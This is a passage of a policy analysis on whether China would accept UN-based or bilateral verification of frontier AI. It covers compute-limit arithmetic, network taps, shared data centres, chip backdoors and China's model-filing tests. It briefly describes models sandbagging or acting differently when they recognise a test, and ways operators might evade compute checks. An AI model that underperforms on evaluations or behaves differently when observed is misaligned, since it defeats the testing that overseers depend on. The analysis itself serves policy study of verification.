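An American president might find it harder to leave an AI treaty with most of the world's governments than a deal with China alone, though Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement twice. Beijing prefers the United Nations for its own reasons. On 31 July 2026, its ambassador there, Fu Cong, called the UN "the main channel and the main platform for global governance on AI" (*China: UN a solid platform for AI cooperation*, China Daily, 2026).

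The Chinese government called the UN the "main channel" for governance in a white paper in June, according to Wang Junsheng (2026) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in *让人工智能技术更好造福人类社会*, and the foreign ministry repeated the phrase in September. Fixed phrases of this sort signal a settled policy, but this policy concerns governance in general, and the phrase does not commit China to letting a UN body verify anything.

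### Why Beijing might prefer it

Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so a rule negotiated there would be harder to dismiss as American. This would answer the main objection of both Cai and Yuyuan Tantian.

The Security Council veto would protect China from UN sanctions but would not keep inspectors out of a data centre, because it covers only the Council's own decisions. When the IAEA finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the Council, where China or the United States can block sanctions. An AI inspectorate that worked the same way could expose a Chinese violation, but the UN could not punish China for it. American negotiators would probably see UN enforcement as useless against China and insist on keeping their own sanctions available.

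China has also spent years winning support for its AI diplomacy among developing countries. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), the General Assembly adopted by consensus China's 2024 resolution on helping them build AI capacity, and about eighty countries and UN entities belong to a "Group of Friends" on the subject. Their backing would help Beijing present inspections to a domestic audience as something other than a concession to Washington. So far, though, these governments have mostly asked for things other than verification. At Fu's briefing, a Zambian diplomat said that a lack of computing power held back most African countries, and Pakistan's ambassador asked for data, models and technical support.

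Beijing would accept international inspectors more readily than American officials, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state reject individual inspectors in advance. But many of the people who understand frontier training work for American companies, so an AI inspectorate would struggle without them. UN inspections can also be used for espionage. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, and China's security ministry probably remembers those reports.

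### What exists for AI today

"Under the United Nations" could mean anything from an annual conference to inspectors at the gate.

| Arrangement | Example outside AI | AI equivalent in December 2026 | Access to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN body with its own inspectors | The commissions that searched Iraq for weapons after 1991 | None | None |
| Independent treaty body linked to the UN | IAEA, OPCW | None with inspectors | None |
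| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | None; experts assess evidence |
| Forum for discussion | Annual climate conferences | Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None; governments exchange views |

The Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after Iraq had lost a war, and China could veto any similar measure against itself. An independent body like the IAEA or the OPCW is a more realistic model. Each has its own treaty, members and budget, and China already receives inspectors from both.

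The General Assembly created the AI panel and the Dialogue with one resolution on 26 August 2025, as Xinhua reported. The panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI and report to the Dialogue each year. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said sovereignty had to be one of the guiding principles.

The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI. The panel could eventually help negotiators agree on which abilities are dangerous enough to check, but it cannot determine whether a particular unreleased model has them.

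Governments held the first session of the Dialogue in Geneva the following week. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The next session is due in New York in May 2027, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

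Beijing's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is an independent treaty body whose founding convention 29 countries have signed. Fu said it would complement the UN through capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and AI applications.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI did not recommend an AI agency in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but left open the possibility of later creating a body with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious.

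Any such body would have to deal with military AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the General Assembly left military uses aside when it met on AI in September 2025, while the Security Council discussed them. An inspectorate that grew out of the Assembly's work would therefore probably start with civilian AI, but it would soon come across data centres that also have defence customers.

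### Liao Fan's proposal

On 9 September 2026, the state-run *Guangming Daily* published an article by Liao Fan (2026), *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理*. Liao directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The headline of an English summary, ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), attributed a demand for UN controls to "Beijing", but Liao does not speak for the government, and his proposal is milder than the headline.

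Liao wants governments to agree on common goals and norms for AI within the UN framework. He recommends better technology and stronger industry regulation to address faults within AI systems, such as bias and security flaws. For misuse by terrorists and criminals, he recommends that governments share information and coordinate regulation, and suggests borrowing from the nuclear non-proliferation regime.

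That regime depends on inspecting states, but Liao invokes it only against non-state groups, which Washington and Beijing could both oppose without inspecting each other. A Chinese laboratory with a dangerous unreleased model would fall mainly under the industry regulation he recommends for faults in AI systems, and he does not propose a foreign role in it. The cross-border oversight he calls for covers ethical problems such as algorithmic discrimination and misuse of data. He also objects to restricting another country's AI development in the name of security, an objection Beijing could raise against a strict treaty.

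Other Chinese scholars describe the UN's role similarly. In *The United Nations as the "Main Channel" for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026) write that the UN is strengthening this role by providing platforms, shaping norms and building countries' capacity. A government could support all three activities without accepting inspections.

### What the UN's scientific advisers think could be checked

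In its 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board says that outsiders can already check, or will soon be able to check, several things about a developer, including how much compute it has, where that compute is, where its training data came from and whether it followed its declared safety procedures. Present methods cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings. The board consists of independent scientists and states that its views are not necessarily those of the UN.

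Under a system that the board calls promising, a developer would notify either its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the compute would confirm the notice before the run began. Beijing would care a great deal about who received the notice, because an international body would know in advance about every large training run. A company like Alibaba, which also runs its own data centres, could end up confirming its own notice.

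The board adds that such a system could support licensing, in which only certified developers from participating countries could use large amounts of compute. Chinese officials would probably see this as another form of export control.

The brief also gives a reason to do without UN inspectors. The board finds hardware verification particularly attractive when the parties have no auditor they all trust, because the evidence would come from the machines. However, expert opinion ranges from the view that such hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that it is impossible. An international body would still be useful, since the board wants several countries to audit the equipment together for hidden backdoors. China showed its concern about backdoors in July 2025, when its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected ones in the H20 chip.

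The board expects some governments to resist verification because they see it as too intrusive a way of governing "their domestic matters". One of its answers is a neutral data centre that rival governments would build and guard together. China could send a model there for testing without admitting foreigners to its own facilities, though it might still send the wrong model.

### Biological weapons and weapons in space

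China has called for verification in other fields for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The talks collapsed, but Chinese diplomats have kept calling for a protocol and blaming Washington for blocking it.

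These calls are weak evidence of what China would accept. A government that wanted inspections would make such calls, but so would one that wanted the credit and expected Washington to keep refusing. China's behaviour in the negotiations is better evidence, because visits to Chinese laboratories were then a real prospect. China was more cautious about intrusive visits than the European governments were.

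In 2008, China and Russia submitted their draft of a treaty against placing weapons in space to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva linked to the UN, and they revised it in 2014. Neither version had a verification system, which the sponsors left to a possible later protocol. In 2006, they had argued that verification was too difficult for the time being and that countries could negotiate a treaty without it. The United States objected that nobody could confirm compliance and that countries could still build ground-based anti-satellite missiles, like the one China had used to destroy one of its own satellites in 2007.

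The idea that Beijing supports verification only for show does not quite fit its record. China did ask for checks that Washington was blocking and leave them out of its own draft space treaty. But it could have added inspections to that draft to impress other governments, knowing that the Americans were likely to reject the treaty anyway. It may have believed its technical argument, which has some merit because a satellite in orbit is very hard to inspect. It may also have been reluctant to endorse visits to Chinese launch sites. A sceptic would also have to explain why China still hosts chemical weapons inspectors.

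Beijing has not demanded UN inspections of every frontier AI laboratory, although it could do so with little risk of getting them because Washington opposes UN control of AI. In its main statements, it asks instead for common rules, help for developing countries and a central role for the UN. It may not have worked out a position on inspections, or it may be wary of making a demand that a later American president could accept.

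The Biological Weapons Convention could yet provide a better test of Beijing's willingness to accept verification. In September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. If he followed this with a proposal that included laboratory visits, China would have to say which laboratories it would open.

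### The sceptical case

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) offers a commercial explanation for Beijing's interest in the UN. Wong and Fedasiuk, both fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue that China's AI rules protect the Party first, by controlling what models learn and what they may say about politically sensitive topics. If other countries copy these rules, Chinese models will already comply, while American companies will have to censor their products, build separate versions or leave the market. China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia. Wong and Fedasiuk add that Beijing gains diplomatically even if its engagement has been "more performative than substantive".

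The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* similarly argues that Xi's promise of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries is a way of exporting Chinese norms. If this is right, Beijing already gets much of what it wants from UN diplomacy, and inspections would bring it only disadvantages.

The article by Wong and Fedasiuk is stronger on markets than on verification. Their main evidence concerns standards and exports, and they mention in passing that China's engagement may be performative. They want Washington to take part in multilateral bodies instead of leaving them to Beijing. American diplomats in those bodies could ask China, in front of the governments whose approval it seeks, whether it would accept checks on its own developers.

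In a partial reply that month, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) defended bilateral talks while calling scepticism about them "appropriate". It argued that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Washington therefore has a reason to negotiate even if it doubts China's motives. A government with selfish motives may still accept inspectors if the terms are good enough, as China did with its audit files, but Carnegie's argument does not show that Beijing would admit them for AI.

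### The forum that Washington rejects

Even if putting verification under the UN persuaded Beijing to accept it, the current US administration would probably refuse. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the administration has also attacked other countries and multinational organisations that seek to coordinate on matters such as bias and privacy.

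The UN's role had become divisive by November 2026, when a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Russia had sponsored the draft, which supported the scientific panel and the Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*. Russian sponsorship probably lost it some votes. Still, only 43% of the governments taking part supported the draft, even though it dealt with civilian AI and would not have given inspectors any access.

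The United States belongs to the IAEA and the OPCW, so it can accept an international inspectorate that has a narrow task and its own treaty. It would be more likely to accept an AI body of that kind than a UN agency with general authority over the technology.

### A bilateral core

The two governments could instead agree on checks between themselves, then bring the result to the UN. Beijing's preference for the UN as its main channel may leave room for this, since a main channel need not be the only one and China is already discussing AI with Washington. Xue Lan (2026), who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, supports a similar division of labour in *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建*, published in the *Guangming Daily* in October. He would leave technical standards and the mutual recognition of safety tests largely to standards bodies and research institutes, and take the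 most sensitive issues to talks between major powers or within small groups. Xue also calls for mechanisms that are "verifiable", though he does not say who should verify them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries secured changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the final text the following June. China, then outside the UN, denounced the treaty as a superpower plot and did not join until 1992. Developing countries might react similarly to an AI agreement between the United States and China, and Cai has already warned against governing AI through a closed club.

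For AI, the core might be an exchange of signed test results or chip counts between Beijing and Washington. Both governments could send a summary to the UN panel and let other countries join later on the same terms. The Center for American Progress argues that measures between the two countries require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. Two governments could establish a shared interest more easily than all 193 UN members could. This arrangement would give Beijing UN recognition without requiring Washington to accept a UN inspectorate.

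But Beijing would lose much of what makes the UN attractive. It would have to show its secrets to Americans, and the countries whose support it values would have had no say in the rules. Inspectors from third countries acceptable to both sides, such as Singapore, might solve the first problem if enough of them had the necessary skills. Opening the draft to amendment before the two governments signed it would help with the second problem but slow the negotiation.

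UN approval would also do little to hold Washington to the agreement. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran, but Trump later withdrew the United States from it.

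## Limiting verification to narrow technical questions

Whichever body carried out the checks, Beijing would have less to object to if they revealed less. Inspectors, or machines in their place, might therefore ask a single technical question, such as whether any training run in a data centre exceeded an agreed size. The argument for this approach has three steps:

1. China's main objections to verification concern what foreigners would learn beyond the fact they came to check.
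2. Engineers can design checks that reveal that fact and little else.
3. Beijing would therefore be more likely to accept such checks.

Limiting verification to narrow technical questions could ease China's concerns about espionage and about exposing smuggled chips and defence customers. But China may also want to hide the fact being verified, such as how many AI chips it has, and even a very discreet check would reveal that. Discretion also would not help if Beijing disliked the limit or thought Americans had written it. Much of the engineering needed for such checks is also unfinished.

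### Narrow subjects and narrow disclosure

Xiao Qian and Dong Ting, both at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, would narrow the work in different ways. Xiao wants Beijing and Washington to take on only a few subjects. In *Beyond the AI Race* (May 2026), she argued that they should begin with "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared". In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), she proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, and voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber activities that both sides consider unacceptable. None of this would let one country check the other's models. She also thinks the main obstacles to work on misuse by criminals and terrorists are political, and asks both sides to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting.

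Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, proposes limiting what each check discloses. Dong argues that governments are wrong to try to rebuild trust before cooperating, since Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because trust was missing. Before a model's release, third parties would run repeatable tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing attack code. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model had run, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography would let an outsider confirm these facts without seeing the model's weights or data.

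Dong's proposal is much closer to verification than Xiao's, though much of the article criticises American standards and Dong does not say who would test Chinese models. Dong is also optimistic about cryptography, but purely mathematical proofs add so much computation that most proposals for frontier models rely on trusted hardware instead.

Neither scholar speaks for the government. The closest official remark is vague. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said before the May summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China.

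### Subjects on which the two countries might cooperate

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found a fair amount of overlap in their concerns, including algorithmic transparency and the reliability of AI systems. This overlap helps set an agenda for talks, but it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept verification, because both governments can want reliable AI without wanting anyone to check their own systems. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, also points to disagreements over the role of bodies like the United Nations.

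In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues assess which kinds of joint work rivals could do safely, considering whether the work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or let one side tamper with the other's systems. They find research on verification relatively safe by these criteria. This makes sense because learning how to measure a training run does little to help an engineer build a better model.

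A narrow scope may also help talks to last. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw this lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. But China cancelled those meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The talks survived that 20-month gap, but a similar gap in monitoring would leave time for several forbidden training runs.

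A very modest approach may involve no checking. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026, thought binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably impossible for now. He proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress separately.

### Three approaches to verification

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published a paper by twelve Chinese and Western specialists. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how governments could turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and discuss three complementary approaches to verifying them:

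- **Oversight-based verification** presumably relies on people and institutions, such as inspectors and auditors.
- **Proof-based verification** presumably relies on evidence about a computation that an outsider can check without repeating all of it.
- **Infrastructure-based verification** presumably relies on the chips, cables and buildings where the computation takes place.

On this reading, oversight could start soonest but would reveal the most to foreigners. The other two mechanisms could reveal less but need more engineering. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with the authorities. The paper commits neither government to anything, but Chinese specialists put their names to a detailed discussion of verifying frontier AI with the United States.

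### How a check could reveal one fact

Governments would want to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's survey. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification to answer such questions. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached outside them, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. A full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat.

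**Network taps** are devices that record data on the cables between chips, like those in Amodo's pilot. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, experts from both sides first vet the device, and analysts later compare the recorded data with what the operator has declared. If the analysis runs on a small computer that both sides have secured, the foreign government needs to receive only the answer "match" or "no match". Engineers could fit taps to existing chips, including Huawei's, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips. Researchers have also not yet shown that the traffic can prove a cluster ran only the declared program.

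Sensors and compute accounting resemble a financial audit. The operator reports every job and the computation it used. Power meters and other sensors provide an estimate of how much work the whole site did. Secured chips rerun samples of the declared jobs to check the reports, and the verifier adds up the computation reported for all the jobs. If the total accounts for all the work the site did, the site ran no secret jobs.

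The accounting has to be precise, because at a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error in the total could conceal the work of 10,000. An operator might also submit code and data designed to give a misleading result when the computation is repeated, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the unsolved problems.

A **mutually verified data centre** resembles the neutral site that the UN's scientific advisers suggested. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines it with simple verification devices in ordinary data centres. Under the principle Harack explained in Lawfare in April 2026, one country runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right code and data were used.

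A Chinese developer might send an encrypted model to the shared site, which would run an agreed test and release only the score. To stop the developer from sending the wrong model, the devices in its own data centre would have to produce evidence that the model it sent was the one it had trained.

Governments could not rely on such a system now. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common goal, which need not limit anyone's AI development.

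In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, points out that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming that they stayed off. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. China is short of AI chips, so it would have a strong reason to avoid leaving the ones it has idle.

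### Counting operations at a declared site

The simplest narrow question is how much compute a training run used. War on the Rocks calls limits on compute the most straightforward to verify, since an agreement could require known data centres to produce logs.

Suppose that China and the United States ban training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A declared Chinese data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that 40% of this capacity does useful work. The site then performs

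100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.

A site with 100,000 chips that performs 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second reaches the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A site with 10,000 of the same chips needs about 290 days.

Inspectors could assume that every chip worked at full speed the whole time, which gives the shortest possible run, so they would not have to rely on the operator's 40% figure.

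| Linked chips | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% use | Time at full use |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 116 days |
| 3,000 | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 3.2 years |

On these figures, a site with 3,000 chips cannot exceed the limit within a year, whatever its owner does with them, so inspectors only need to count the chips once a year. At a larger site, they also need to know how long the chips ran. If a company used 20,000 chips for 50 days, the run cannot have exceeded 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Inspectors can establish this without seeing the code, the data or the model.

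The calculation holds only if the 20,000 chips did not work with others, which inspectors could check by looking at the network cables. The company must also not have saved the model after 50 days and continued training it in a second run. To help inspectors detect this, it could record a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start and end of each run. This short code changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. If one run began where another ended, the fingerprints would match and inspectors would add the two runs' totals. A dishonest company could alter the weights slightly between runs, so inspectors would also want evidence that each supposedly new model had started from random numbers.

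### Sites that nobody has declared

These calculations are useless for a site that inspectors do not know about. Ten thousand hidden chips could complete a forbidden run in about 290 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of that size or ten times larger.

The chips might not need to be in one place. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Twenty sites with 500 chips each could then do the work of one site with 10,000. Each small site would draw about half a megawatt, far too little for satellites to pick it out.

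A register of new chips would help, but it would miss those already in China. Pensalwar's figure of $10 billion in restricted Nvidia chips would equal more than 300,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, the price implied by MIRI's draft. Smugglers charge more, which would lower the count, and many of the chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres. Washington would still want to know where they were before it trusted a Chinese declaration.

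Narrow verification is hard to apply to secret sites. An auditor at a known site can agree in advance to look at one meter, but people searching for a secret site do not know where to look. They need intelligence reports, whistleblowers or the right to visit places that turn out to have no undeclared chips. Beijing might accept metering at declared sites but refuse these searches, and Washington would then know very little about any chips beyond the declared ones.

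### What a narrow check may miss

A company could build a dangerous model within a compute limit by training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by combining several models that each complied with the limit. Tests of the finished model can fail in other ways. Harack and colleagues mention "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability during a test.

Dong, who favours narrow disclosure, acknowledges that models are opaque, that companies update them quickly, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Dong therefore wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed rather than a single certificate. Continuous checks would give outsiders more frequent access, even if each one revealed little.

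Compute limits also weaken as algorithms improve. Negotiators could cut the limit by two-thirds every year to match the rate of algorithmic progress cited in MIRI's draft, but that would bring in many more sites. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, inspectors can clear a site with up to about 3,200 chips by counting them once a year. After two years of cuts, they could clear only sites with up to about 350 chips this way, and after four years about 40. By then, inspectors would need to learn from universities and ordinary businesses how long their chips ran, so a check that began narrow would have spread across much of the economy.

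The 1963 test ban, which did not cover underground explosions, reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades. A compute limit that covered only declared sites could similarly be easy to verify but leave the most worrying work unrestricted.

The earlier model of Beijing's choice can show when narrower checks are worthwhile. With the same numbers, the harm from exposure, *e*, is 0.05, and each percentage point cut from the danger is worth 0.0125 to China. If narrower checks reduce *e* to 0.01, China gains 0.04, which is worth as much as cutting the danger by 3.2 percentage points. China would be better off with intrusive checks if the narrower ones left the danger more than 3.2 percentage points higher than intrusive checks would. The numbers are invented, but a government that took loss of control seriously would have to make this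 comparison.

### The H20 chip

China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control) in the H20 chip shortly after Washington agreed to let the company resume selling it to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains that one bill, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced American chips to verify their location to make smuggling easier to detect. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of one. In August 2025, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the H20 was unsafe.

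The accusation may have had a commercial purpose, since doubts about Nvidia encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. But the suspicion had some basis. AI Frontiers describes two other proposed mechanisms that would control a chip as well as report on it. With "offline licensing", a chip needs a licence to operate, so whoever issues the licences can in effect switch it off. A "fixed set" restricts a chip's network connections so that nobody can add it to a large cluster. Either mechanism would give Washington power over Chinese data centres if the US controlled it.

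Baker and colleagues see a similar danger in verification tools that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A device that only reports would presumably worry Beijing less, although the regulator also complained about tracking.

After the H20 episode, Beijing is unlikely to accept verification that depends on features an American company has built into its chips. It might be more open to a power meter or network tap that Chinese engineers had helped design and could take apart. Americans have similar fears about Chinese equipment. Xiao notes that Washington has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters for security reasons, so an American operator is very unlikely to be allowed to install a Chinese-made meter.

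### Who would build the equipment

Much of the visible development is outside China. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a small group of engineers was working on the technology. Amodo and Lucid Computing are running pilots. If such companies finished their products alone and then offered them to China, they could expect the same questions Nvidia faced.

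Joint production would ease some of the distrust. Arms inspectors have long faced a similar problem, since the host fears that their instruments will spy and the inspectors fear that the host will tamper with them. One solution is for both sides to agree on a published design, make more devices than they need and choose some at random to take apart. If a factory made 100 network taps, ten of which had been tampered with, and examiners dismantled 20, they would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one bad tap, but the chance would fall to 20% if only one were bad.

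The examiners would also have to be able to recognise a backdoor. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and Baker and colleagues say more research is needed on how to check whether a scanned chip matches its design. Older, simpler chips would be easier to examine and might be good enough for a power meter, though probably not for analysing the traffic of a frontier training run.

American and Chinese engineers could start on these problems before their governments agree on any limit. The American think tank IFP recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Xiao's joint working group could host this work. American export controls might restrict it if it involved advanced chips, and both countries' security services would want to vet the participants.

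Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite a Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods. They wanted to find out whether instruments could show that an underground test had stayed below 150 kilotons, the limit in a treaty that the two countries had signed in 1974 but had not ratified. The American method required a cable in a hole near the bomb, which worried the hosts. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed checks, including equipment to stop the cable from picking up signals that might reveal the bomb's design, and the treaty took effect that December. Relations had also improved greatly under Mikhail Gorbachev, so the experiment was not the only reason for the agreement. An AI version could use one cluster of Huawei chips and one of Nvidia chips, each training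 a model of no value while engineers from both countries take measurements.

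## China's own registration and review of AI models

Chinese companies already give the state information about their algorithms and AI services through a procedure called filing, so foreign engineers would not be the first outsiders to examine Chinese AI. The state reviews generative AI services before the public can use them. Filing covers two separate procedures that check different things, which may limit its value as a head start for foreign verification. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this arrangement "dual filing", because a company files its algorithms with the national cyberspace regulator and its generative AI service with the provincial office.

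### The algorithm registry

The older procedure comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. The rules also cover algorithms that generate content, rank search results or dispatch workers, according to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" have to file. The rules don't define these terms, but the terms seem to fit most platforms where large numbers of people read, post or organise.

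A company has ten working days after starting the service to file, so the registry is not a check before release. The company submits its name, the algorithm's type and where it is used, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The cyberspace office then has 30 working days to respond. It issues a number and publishes the entry if the papers are complete, and otherwise refuses and explains why. The rules do not make registration depend on a test of the algorithm. Officials can carry out a separate security assessment, and the company must then give them data and technical help.

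Since 2022, ordinary users have been able to look up filings on the registry's website, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for a company that refuses to file or lies in its filing, though the authorities can also make the company stop updating its content for a time.

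### Filing a generative AI service

The second procedure rests on interim measures that several ministries issued in July 2023. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, again if the service could shape opinion or mobilise people. Before launch, these companies must submit a safety assessment, which they can write themselves or hire an outside tester to write. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by CSET, 2024), the technical document that guided early filings, requires a company that assesses itself to have the report signed by its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal side.

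Officials read the report, and the interim measures also let them ask where the training data came from, how much there was, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. In 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that local cyberspace officials were also asking the models batches of questions.

A company whose filing fails cannot lawfully offer the service to the public, and regulators can suspend a service that is already running. The regulator announces completed filings but does not appear to publish refusals. Companies that build an application on someone else's filed model go through a simpler local registration.

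### What the safety tests measure

The standards committee TC260 issued the technical document in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025, with the main figures unchanged. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a translation of the standard.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
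| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data free of illegal or "unhealthy" content | None | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% by hand and 98% by software |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations (such as leaking trade secrets), harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine. The questions a model must not refuse include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid politics.

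Companies build their own question banks. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company chooses the remaining 870. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the public security ministry. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts because Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

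China's review process barely covers catastrophic risks. The 2024 document advised companies to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for models that could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It included no test questions or pass marks for these risks, and the national standard's requirements omit the advice.

The scoring would suit such risks badly in any case. Suppose a company added 20 questions about biological weapons to a bank of 2,000, and its model answered them all dangerously. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, which would lower the score by about one percentage point, and the model could still pass comfortably. An average reasonably measures how often a chatbot says something offensive, but even one working recipe for a pathogen could be unacceptable.

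### More filings, and some movement towards frontier risks

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filing for 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the total was 748 filed services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed about 50 filings a month in 2026, more than in 2025.

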